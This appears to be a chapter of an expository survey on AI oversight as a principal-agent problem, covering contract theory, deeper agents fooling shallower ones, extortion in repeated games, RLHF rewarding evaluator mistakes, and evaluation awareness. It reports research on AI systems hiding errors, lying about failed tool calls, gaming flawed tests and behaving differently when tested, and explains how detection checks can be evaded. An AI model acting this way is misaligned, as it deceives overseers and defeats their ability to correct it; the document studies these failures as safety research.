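Small changes to a contract model's assumptions can also change its conclusions. In the bonus example, allowing fines reduced the agent's gain from 10 to zero, and adding one action raised it to 22.75. Hanson could fairly answer that every theory leaves something out, and that this is no reason to ignore it. His argument counts against the idea that intelligence alone makes agents worse, since an agent confined to foreseen actions may well serve its principal better if it is smarter. But his opponents are worried about unforeseen actions. A model will show that the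 principal is ruined if it assumes she has overlooked a ruinous action, and that she is fairly safe if it assumes she has overlooked nothing. Contract theory can't determine which assumption fits the overseers of a particular AI.

### Contracts between AI systems

Economists' models of delegation may also apply when the principal is an AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers systems in which a supervising model divides a job among other models and combines their answers. The supervisor can't see everything the others have seen, because each has its own instructions, tools and limited working memory. Each may also withhold its reasoning.

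Rauba and colleagues argue that scheming by such models takes two forms that economists already know. A model that is already working secretly against its principal is taking a hidden action, while one that behaves well until it is trusted enough to misbehave is hiding its type. Hidden actions call for better monitoring or rewards tied to results, and hidden types call for better screening.

These remedies still require foresight. The designer of an incentive scheme usually needs to know which types of agent are possible and what each type wants, even if she doesn't know which type she faces. Gabriel Carroll's work on robust contracts relaxes a similar requirement, that she know every action available to the agent. Rauba and colleagues worry about models that develop goals nobody gave them, and it is hard to design a reward for a model without knowing what it wants. They acknowledge that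 even the idea of a contract with a language model is unclear, and suggest that releasing a model to the public might be the equivalent of signing one.

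## Nested beliefs and the limits of the shallower reasoner

The principal in the bonus example lost money because she overlooked an action. An overseer who knows every action available to the other party can still misjudge that party because her picture of how it thinks is too simple. An agent's depth of mentalising is the number of levels of "I think that you think" it can represent.

Poker roughly illustrates these levels. A player who reads every large bet as a strong hand has a simple model of her opponent. An opponent who knows that she reads bets this way can bluff her, and a player who expects such bluffs can call them.

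### How one agent models another

Researchers formalise this by extending the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. An agent in a POMDP can't see the state of the world and has to infer it. In a well-known example, one of two doors hides a prize worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. Listening for a growl uses up 1 point and gives the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. The agent assigns each door a probability of hiding the tiger and revises it after each growl. With one turn left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the prize is there.

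Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, add a second agent that can also open doors, after which the tiger may move. An ordinary POMDP treats these disturbances as background noise. In their interactive POMDP, the first agent also has to infer what the second agent is like, including what it believes. After each turn, the first agent updates its beliefs as follows:

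b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) · P(a | m) · P(s′ | s, a) · P(o | s′, a) · P(m′ | m, s′, a)

Here s is the state of the world, m is a model of the other agent, a is the other agent's move and o is what the first agent observes. Primes mark values after the turn, and the sum covers every earlier s, m and a. In the order of the terms, the first agent starts with its old belief, predicts the other agent's move, works out how that move changes the world, compares the result with what it observed, and accounts for how the other agent has changed its own mind. The first agent's own move also affects these steps, but the formula omits it for brevity.

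An agent can't nest beliefs about its opponent indefinitely. To perfectly predict an opponent that is predicting it, the agent would need a model of the opponent that contained a complete model of the agent, including the agent's model of the opponent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They therefore stop the nesting at a chosen level, so that each agent can model only agents shallower than itself. Deeper nesting also takes much more computation. If an agent considers ten models at each level, reasoning four levels deep means solving on the order of 10,000 ordinary POMDPs.

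A shallower agent may not notice that it has met a deeper one. Its probabilities have to add up to 100% across the models of other agents that it can represent. If none of those models is right, most of the probability goes to whichever one best fits the behaviour, and more evidence may only make the agent surer of the wrong answer.

Reasoning more deeply about another agent's beliefs can help predict what that agent will do, but the deeper reasoner is not always the better predictor. An AI could predict an overseer's verdicts from a record of her past ones without representing her beliefs. And an agent that reasons more deeply will still predict badly if it is wrong about how the other agent thinks.

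### A sender that passes as random

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a repeated ultimatum game between computer programs, in which a deeper agent exploits a shallower one. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. They split the money as offered if the receiver accepts, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses.

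The receiver could model three types of sender, none of which had a model of the receiver. One made random offers. The other two were self-interested, opening with offers near zero and raising them after refusals. One of these always kept at least a tenth of the money, and the other at least half. The receiver handled all three well. It recognised the self-interested senders by their low opening offers and refused until they would go no higher. Refusing can't influence a random sender, so it accepted whatever that sender offered.

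Alon and colleagues then introduced a deeper sender that could simulate the receiver's beliefs and replies. It opened with a fairly high offer. To see why this works, suppose that the receiver initially considers the three types equally likely. A random sender picks any one of the 11 possible offers 9.1% of the time, while a self-interested sender might open with an offer of half only 0.5% of the time. After an opening offer of half, the probability that the receiver assigns to a random sender rises from 33% to

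9.1 / (9.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 90%

The deeper sender then cut its offers sharply. The low offers didn't expose it, because a random sender is as likely to offer a tenth as a half, and the receiver kept accepting. On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected if it had the lower minimum, and 70% more if it had the higher one.

Reasoning more deeply than one opponent does not protect a player against one that reasons more deeply still. In a second, zero-sum game, a player that had learned to fool a shallower opponent was fooled by a deeper one, whose surprising moves it attributed to random error.

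### Noticing a deception without understanding it

The receiver can't work out what the deeper sender is doing, but it can notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues gave it two checks. The first tests whether the sender's behaviour is typical of any type the receiver can model. The receiver can simulate many sequences of offers from each type, compress them with an ordinary file-compression program, and see whether the real sequence shrinks by a similar amount. A sender that repeats one low offer produces a sequence that compresses too well to be random. The second check compares the receiver's total reward so far with the range it would expect from each type.

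If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it concludes that it faces something it cannot model and stops acting on its beliefs. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every offer from then on. In the second game, it switches to minimax play, choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad.

With these checks in place, the deeper sender still posed as random, but it had to vary its offers and include enough high ones to keep the receiver's total plausible. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's income to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

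A smaller income gap does not necessarily make the receiver richer. Alon and colleagues tested 25 combinations of strictness for the two checks. Against the deeper sender with the lower minimum, the receiver's average income ranged from almost nothing to nearly half a unit per round. With some combinations, the receiver earned less than half of what it would have earned without the defence. The deeper sender with the higher minimum complied with the checks only when they were lenient, because it would have lost by making the offers that stricter checks required.

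Strict checks also caused false alarms against senders that really were random. The receiver then refused all further offers, which cost it money and could not influence these senders because they ignore refusals. No combination was best against all three senders.

### Why a threat works better on a good predictor

Permanent refusal costs the receiver money too, so it works best as a threat that the receiver never has to carry out, which requires a sender that can foresee it. Suppose a sender offers a tenth each round, and the receiver would detect this after four rounds and refuse everything afterward. The sender would end up with 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units and the receiver with 0.4, whereas an even split in every round would give each of them 6. A sender that can simulate the receiver will foresee the refusal and offer more, so being predictable helps the receiver here. A sender that can't may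 make the low offers anyway, trigger the refusal and leave both of them worse off.

In this example, the threat deters a sender from making low offers in every round only if detection takes at most six rounds, since seven low offers would already earn it 6.3. The threat also weakens towards the end of the game. If detection takes four rounds and the sender knows the game lasts 12, it can split the money evenly for eight rounds and then cut its offers, earning 7.6 in total. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the defence should allow for last-minute betrayal.

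An agent that predicts its overseer well can also tell when she is bluffing. Alon and colleagues programmed their receiver to refuse, so the sender had no reason to doubt that it would. An overseer who threatens to switch off a system that her business depends on may back down, and an AI with a good model of her will expect this. The threat is more credible if she can carry it out without serious harm to the business, for instance because she has kept a workable alternative to the AI. A rule that stops the AI automatically would also help if she can't easily override it.

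### What the checks miss

Alon and colleagues assume that the deeper sender knows exactly how both checks work, so it can predict when they will fire and take as much as possible without setting them off. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. The checks limit how much the sender can take but don't make it reveal what it is.

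The reward check works only if the harm shows up in the reward that the overseer observes. In the bonus example, the principal expected 80% of tasks to pass inspection, but 95% passed. The reward check could have caught this because it flags totals that are too high as well as too low. But an agent who knew about the check could fake 73% of his tasks and slack on the rest, 40% of which would succeed anyway, so that about 80% would pass, as the principal expects. His average gain would fall from 22.75 to about 19.3 per task, still nearly twice what he earns from honest work. The principal would lose about 9 per task instead of 23.75.

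The behaviour check might still catch him if his fakes differ from honest work in a way she can observe. The players in Alon and colleagues' second game had to rely on this check alone, because they learned their rewards only at the end. The check was enough in that game because the deeper player's moves were unlike anything the shallower player expected. The shallower player switched to minimax play, the deeper player adapted, and neither gained at the other's expense.

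Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar check on a language model's outputs could detect attempts to manipulate users, but they did not test this. Such a check would need a good account of how the model normally behaves in each context. Without one, an overseer could easily mistake an honest but unfamiliar answer for a deceptive one.

### Extortion without prediction

A player can also exploit an opponent without predicting the opponent's moves. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed this for a game where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing.

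One of their extortionate strategies looks only at the previous round. The extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated, 1/2 if only she did, and 7/26 if only her opponent did. She never cooperates after both have defected. Press and Dyson proved that over a long game these probabilities enforce

extortioner's average score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average score − 1)

whatever the opponent does. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns him about 1.91 per round and her 3.73. A longer memory doesn't help him. She can choose a multiplier larger than 3, but as it rises his best score falls towards 1, which leaves him little reason to cooperate.

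An opponent who simply adjusts his play to raise his own score will tend to end up cooperating fully. Press and Dyson argue that he can do better only if he realises that the extortioner might change her strategy in response to him. He can then refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their scores, in the hope of better terms. This turns the game into an ultimatum game. But if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, refusing won't get him better terms.

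The same problem applies to exploitation that arises through selection in training. A model that has learned to produce outputs in its evaluator's blind spot, without representing her reactions, won't be deterred by her refusal because it can't foresee it. Refusal could still work indirectly if it led developers to retrain the model.

### How people respond to extortion

People often resist even an extortioner that cannot respond. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program with a fixed strategy. Some programs were extortionate, while others were generous, encouraging cooperation without trying to come out ahead. The students didn't know which kind they were playing.

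The extortionate programs out-earned their human opponents, as the theory predicts, but they made only 19–21 cents per round, while the generous programs made about 24. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortioners and 68% against generous programs, although both kinds offered similar financial incentives to cooperate. Against the stronger extortioner, a player who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program about 2.9 cents.

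Hilbe and colleagues point out that this kind of extortion is hard to spot because no single move reveals it. Many students may have resisted it just by responding to their opponent's last move. They were almost four times as likely to cooperate if the opponent had cooperated in the previous round. Like the receiver's checks in the ultimatum game, this rule limits exploitation without requiring anyone to understand the exploitation. The students' refusals couldn't change the programs, but anyone choosing which program to use would have earned more with a generous one.

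Refusal is less effective against an opponent who cares about finishing ahead. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) paid a bonus to whichever of two human players finished with more. Extortioners then held out against their partners' resistance, and the partners gave in. An AI that gains from outperforming a rival may likewise accept shared losses.

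Theoretical work on evolving populations suggests that extortioners do badly, partly because they defect against one another. But *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that they do significantly better when the two players come from separate populations, as an AI and its human overseer do. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that they can also persist if they recognise one another, which might be easy for copies of the same AI.

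### Language models in repeated games

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of those strategies and sometimes better. When an opponent changed strategy partway through a game, they detected the change and responded within a few rounds. This suggests that an overseer's refusal might influence a language model even if the model hadn't foreseen it, although losing points in a game is a much simpler signal than most feedback from an overseer.

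An overseer could also try to learn how the deeper agent behaves, instead of falling back on refusal. Alon and colleagues warn that this could become a resource-intensive arms race, and that an agent aware of her learning could manipulate it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) demonstrates such manipulation between language models. In several repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, one model steered another's learning, purely through how it played, towards outcomes that maximised the first model's payoff. The same method helped models coordinate in games where both could benefit. The learners were language models, not people, but an overseer may be open to similar steering if she revises her expectations only from what an AI chooses to show her.

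## When training rewards the evaluator's judgment instead of the truth

An AI may influence its overseer by choosing what she sees, and her verdicts influence the AI during training. Rewarding the AI for matching her verdicts is the same as rewarding it for being correct, except when she is wrong. In those cases, the AI scores better by matching her mistake than by giving the correct answer.

### The vault and the human simulator

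In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to get an AI to report what it knows. In its main example, an AI operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond, and people watch the diamond through a camera. The AI has learned to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The video looks normal, but the AI may have had to represent the theft internally to predict it. People would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there.

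Developers could train a reporter, an extra component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions in plain language. They would show people many videos, record their answers and train the reporter to match them. Two kinds of reporter would do well at this: a translator, which reports what the AI knows, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. They give the same answer wherever people judge correctly. In the case of the photograph, the translator says that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says that it is there.

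If the developers collect 10,000 answers and all of them are right, both reporters score 100%. If people were fooled in 100 cases, the honest reporter scores 99% and the human simulator still scores 100%, so the errors favour the simulator. Collecting a million answers of the same kind would change neither score. Better checks help up to a point. If inspectors enter the vault in some cases, training on their answers will penalise a reporter that simulates someone who only watches the video, but not one that simulates someone who has also read the inspection report. That second reporter will still mislead people about any theft that inspectors would miss.

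Training would not necessarily produce a human simulator. The outcome depends on which reporter is easier to learn, and simulating a person's reasoning may be harder than translating what the AI already represents. The 2021 report considered several ways to favour the honest reporter, such as penalising complicated or slow ones, and described a possible failure for each. AI systems have since become fairly good at predicting human judgments, which probably makes simulation easier.

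A simple version of the problem appeared in a 2017 experiment that Lang and Forré recount. Developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators judged it from video. The hand sometimes just stayed in front of the ball, and evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball rewarded it.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches when evaluators have only partial information. An evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log file, and considers which courses of events s′ could have produced it. She judges by the average value of those possibilities:

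apparent value = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

B is the probability she gives to each possibility, and G is that possibility's true value to her. Standard RLHF assumes she saw everything, so it trains the AI to maximise apparent value.

An evaluator overestimates an AI when its apparent value is higher than its true value, and underestimates it when its apparent value is lower. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained AI with a reference AI, here the one that would serve the evaluator best. In deceptive inflation, the trained AI looks better than the reference and the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, the trained AI is worse than the reference but the evaluator underestimates it less, because it has given up too much true value to make a good impression.

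They prove that if the behaviour that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, the trained AI must show at least one of these failures. The reason is simple. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The trained AI has a higher apparent value than the reference and a lower true value. So either its overestimation is higher or its underestimation is lower. (The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what she sees, and that training has unlimited comparisons to learn from.)

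In one of their examples, an AI installs software and leaves a log for the evaluator. The values here are illustrative: a successful installation is worth 10, skipping it is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6. The log is blank if the AI skips the installation or hides a failure. In the first case below, half of attempted installations succeed, and an evaluator who sees a blank log thinks the AI is equally likely to have skipped the installation or hidden a failure. In the second, only 10% succeed, and she is 90% sure when she sees a blank log that the AI hid a failure.

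| | First case: true value | First case: apparent value | Second case: true value | Second case: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2 | 3.5 | −4.4 | −3.86 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −3 | 0 | −5.4 |

In the first case, the AI learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, it should skip the job, but a blank log would look suspicious, so it attempts an installation that will probably fail and shows the evaluator the error, which is overjustification. When Lang and colleagues simulated training with these odds, standard RLHF led to these choices in both cases. The second result suggests that overseers may not solve the problem by being more suspicious.

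The evaluator errs in the first case because she doesn't know how the AI behaves. If she knew that it always attempts the installation and hides errors, she would read every blank log as a hidden failure, and hiding errors would look no better than it is. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value are always equal on average for an evaluator who knows exactly how the AI behaves and reasons perfectly. They call this case unrealistic, but it shows that partial information misleads her only because she can't predict the AI well enough to infer what she doesn't see.

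### Two experiments from 2024

Wen and colleagues tested question answering with 35 evaluators and programming with 10 students. The evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after reading the model's argument for one of them. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The team trained the question-answering model once with a reward model specialised for the task and once with a general one built from users' preferences between chatbots.

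| | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the specialised reward, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Nor do a few gullible people, because most individual evaluators got worse.

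After RLHF, the question-answering model's invented evidence became more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, all of which incorrect programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training method. However, the models were small and the evaluators had limited time. The study didn't test whether the models would also have misled more skilled evaluators.

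Williams and colleagues, who found that a model could learn to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice, also tried to prevent such behaviour. In one simulated task, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which is a case of deceptive inflation. When the researchers had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by bringing up bad weather at the destination.

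Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful advice in therapy-style conversations, but it made the model look safer on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on these tests as it had before training. The tests didn't contain the cues that set off its bad behaviour, so it didn't need to recognise that it was being tested. The targeting still occurred when the researchers removed the hints that some users were gullible, as long as something else distinguished those users.

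Paid annotators are harder to target this way. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate a particular answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, such as exploiting their shared blind spots.

### When training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user says or implies even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied when training makes it worse. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in a share p of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. After idealised training, the share that agrees is

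p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. Here r is the score from the reward model and β measures how hard training pushes for high scores. Agreement rises if m₁ is greater than m₀.

For example, suppose the model initially agrees 30% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 1 point and every correction 0. Training raises agreement to 54% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 2. If the model had initially agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 2 would have raised agreement to 7%. Training amplifies a tendency the model already has, so a model that is confident of the facts is less at risk.

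Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and had public reward models score them. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30–40% of the questions. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, but reduced it on the others. So the same training can make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more honest on others, and an average across all questions could hide both changes.

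The reward model's bias comes from the people whose preferences it learned, but their strong objections to a few bad answers can outweigh many mild preferences for flattery. Suppose annotators compare a correction with ten agreeing answers. They prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the correction to the tenth 99% of the time. The reward model works in log-odds, and the log-odds of preferring agreement average (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 ≈ −0.09. It therefore slightly favours the correction, even though annotators preferred agreement more often than not.

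Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, since she may believe any misconception it contains. They haven't tested this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users should produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent annotators, and developers could reduce it by changing who rates the answers.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers leaves out most of what the annotator cares about but keeps the link between agreement and approval. The argument is convincing about collecting more of the same data, but it goes too far in covering all preference data, since the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured corrections on most questions.

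Developers could also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would bring agreement back to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size prevents the increase in agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test their version in training. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect one may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, much as the booking assistant did.

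### Training on the AI's own outputs

Evaluators may even reward something they dislike. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones didn't. They then applied RLHF, with GPT-4.1 in place of the annotators, and the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79% of the time. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices scored the one with the word higher 77% of the time, because the answers GPT-4.1 had chosen for their quality also tended to mention "AI".

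RLHF can amplify an unwanted feature because it compares answers that the model itself produces. If the model puts the feature only in its good answers, annotators have no good answer without it to choose. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, where the feature was a word, people who rated the same kind of answers also favoured those with the word because they were better. The researchers deliberately linked the feature to quality, so they showed that RLHF can amplify such a link but not that models develop one on their own. They got similar results with features that matter more, including political propaganda and a drive for self-preservation, when they chose the highest-scoring of several answers.

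A model could exploit this link without representing its evaluator. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs that training does create such a representation. They rewarded models for passing a flawed set of programming tests and measured real success with a complete set. In the main experiment, the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

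Throughout training, the researchers asked the model whether given programs were correct, whether the flawed tests would accept them, and how a wrong program might pass. The model got better at judging correctness first, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at explaining how to exploit the difference, all before it gamed the tests often. These abilities predicted later gaming even while gaming was rare. When the researchers temporarily rewarded real success, gaming fell but the abilities remained, and gaming quickly returned when they restored the flawed reward. Suppressing the patterns associated with these abilities in the model's internal state also reduced gaming, which suggests that the model was using what it had learned about the tests.

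The evaluator in this experiment was a fixed program, which is much easier to learn than a person, but the result is directly relevant to the vault problem. Late in training, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a solution was wrong but would pass the tests, then submitted it. The model could distinguish the truth from the evaluator's verdict, so an honest reporter would have had knowledge to translate. The experiment also shows that a model can learn what is true and still act on what its evaluator will accept.

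### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

The belief models that Lang and Forré propose could correct mistaken feedback. If an evaluator praised the robot hand because she thought it had grasped the ball, developers should conclude that she values grasping and reward actual grasping.

In their model, an outcome's value is the sum, over its features, of how strongly each is present times how much the evaluator cares about it. She rates the outcome by the features she believes are present, which may differ from the real ones. A simplified version of one of their examples has two features, whether a program works and whether it has a security flaw. Let w be the value of working and v the value of a flaw.

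Suppose she gives 1 point to a program that works and has no flaw, so w = 1. She also gives 1 point to a working program whose flaw she missed. A developer who takes the second rating at face value will conclude that w + v = 1, so v = 0 and security flaws are harmless. A developer who knows that she missed the flaw will instead treat the second rating as more evidence that w = 1. That avoids the false conclusion but leaves v unknown, so a reward that favours security flaws would fit her ratings just as well.

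Now she sees a third program, which works but has an obvious flaw, and rates it −4. Since she noticed this flaw, w + v = −4, so v = −5. The developer can tell that the second program is also worth −4 to her, although she rated it 1. Without the belief model, a reward model trained on all three ratings could learn to punish only the flaws she notices.

There is no ambiguity if every change to w and v that keeps all her ratings the same also keeps the true value of every possible outcome the same. Lang and Forré prove that this holds if the real features of every outcome can be made by adding and subtracting (with any weights) the features she believed she saw. In the example, the real features of the second program are those she saw in the third. She can therefore be wrong about many outputs, as long as she correctly recognises each important feature somewhere. If she never notices security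 flaws in any program, we can't tell from her ratings how much she minds them.

Lang and colleagues had earlier tried a similar correction in simulations of the software installer and a related task. When training took the evaluator's beliefs into account, the AI chose the best action in three of four cases where standard RLHF failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth case, the AI still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was set to hide errors, so the ratings weren't enough to determine how much the evaluator valued each of those two kinds of success.

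Developers have to know the evaluator's errors to correct for them. In the example, someone had to know that the second program had a flaw and that she had missed it, and a developer who knew that could have changed the rating. The method is useful only if developers can describe her errors in general, for instance that she misses flaws in long programs, and apply this to outputs that nobody has checked. They could learn some of these patterns by having experts examine a small sample thoroughly, but any errors the experts share with her would stay in the data.

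Lang and Forré accept that developers can't specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly, or even list all the features she cares about. Lang and colleagues prove that if the feedback leaves no ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of her beliefs leads to only a slightly wrong estimate of what she values, although this guarantee weakens as her beliefs come closer to leaving an ambiguity. Lang and Forré also show that developers can use a broader model that includes her true beliefs as one possibility, provided that it leaves no ambiguity either. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain the concepts people use.

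Developers could use an AI's knowledge of people to model the overseer's beliefs and correct her feedback, but she would then depend on that AI to describe her own mistakes. Training another AI on the corrected feedback would also reward it for exploiting errors in that description. Lang and colleagues note that developers could avoid modelling her beliefs by letting her ask the AI what really happened. Developers would then need a way to tell an honest answer from that of a human simulator, which says what a person would believe.

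## When a model can tell that it is being tested

Developers could check whether an AI answers honestly by asking it questions they already know the answers to. But an AI that can pick out those questions could answer them honestly and mislead people about everything else. The ability to tell tests from real use is called evaluation awareness.

Evaluation awareness differs from the ability to predict a verdict. It concerns when the overseer is looking, not what she will conclude from what she sees. An employee who knows that his manager never checks taxi receipts can pad them every month. An employee who knows only that she checks claims in March and September can pad anything he likes in the other ten months, however good she is at spotting it. He doesn't need her to have a blind spot, so making her a better judge of expense claims won't stop him. (Volkswagen's diesel software, which reduced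 emissions when it detected a test, exploited the same kind of knowledge.)

Overseers predict an AI's behaviour largely by testing it. If it behaves differently during tests, their predictions become less accurate, and the AI's predictive advantage over them grows even if it learns nothing new about how they judge.

### What a clean test record is worth

An overseer who infers from a model's good behaviour in tests that it will behave well in use relies on two assumptions. The first is that the tests represent the situations in which the model will be used. The second is that the model either cannot tell tests from use or behaves the same way in both. A larger and more varied set of tests supports the first assumption but may not support the second.

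cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls consistent behaviour across the two settings "evaluation invariance". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asks Claude for this in the document that sets out its intended character. A model with this property could recognise every test without making the results misleading. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the opposite case: if models often notice audits and can strategically conceal their aims when they do, we shouldn't expect audits to catch them.

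Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model misbehaves in real use, and runs 20 tests. A misbehaving model would misbehave in a fifth of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. A well-behaved model passes them all. If the model passes every test, Bayes' rule gives

P(misbehaves | clean record) = 0.2c / (0.2c + 0.8)

where c is the probability that a misbehaving model would pass all 20. If it recognises each test independently with probability r, then c = (1 − 0.2(1 − r))²⁰. But the tests may share a giveaway, such as the same invented company, so that the model recognises either all of them or none. In that case, c = r + (1 − r) × 0.8²⁰.

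| Chance of recognising a test | Chance that the model misbehaves, if it recognises tests independently | Chance that the model misbehaves, if the tests share a giveaway |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| 90% | 14.3% | 18.4% |

With a shared giveaway and 90% recognition, the developer's estimate after a clean record is 18.4%, close to her original 20%, whether she runs 20 tests or 200. If the model recognized each test independently, going from 20 tests to 200 would lower her estimate from 14.3% to 0.4%. So a developer may gain more from varying how she builds her tests than from running more of them.

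The calculation assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it also suspected a test in 90% of real sessions, it would behave well in most of them. The danger depends on how well the model can tell tests from real use, and a high rate of suspicion during tests doesn't measure that by itself.

### Measuring recognition

Researchers can ask a model whether an interaction is a test, as Laine and colleagues (2024) and Needham and colleagues (2025) did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test while responding to the original prompt, since the question itself could raise the suspicion.

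Researchers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "This appears to be a test", an example from *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). This method misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. To find those cases, researchers train simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to distinguish contexts that resemble tests from those that resemble real use.

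These measures can disagree. As *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) explains, a model may represent the difference between tests and use without acting on it, or change its behaviour because of superficial formatting without having any general notion of a test. The paper measures the effect on behaviour as

gap = |S₁ − S₂|

where S is a safety score, such as the share of harmful requests refused, in two versions of the same task that differ in how much they look like a test. It checks the method on harmless prompts, where the gap should be close to zero. The formula drops the sign, so a large gap could mean that the model looks safer under test or less safe.

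Developers now report on test awareness in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to cheema, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. The percentages count scores of 6 or more, which require evidence that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. Taken literally, this excludes transcripts in which the model recognised the test but didn't act differently. cheema finds the card's wording confusing and complains that it omits the direction and size of the change in the model's behaviour.

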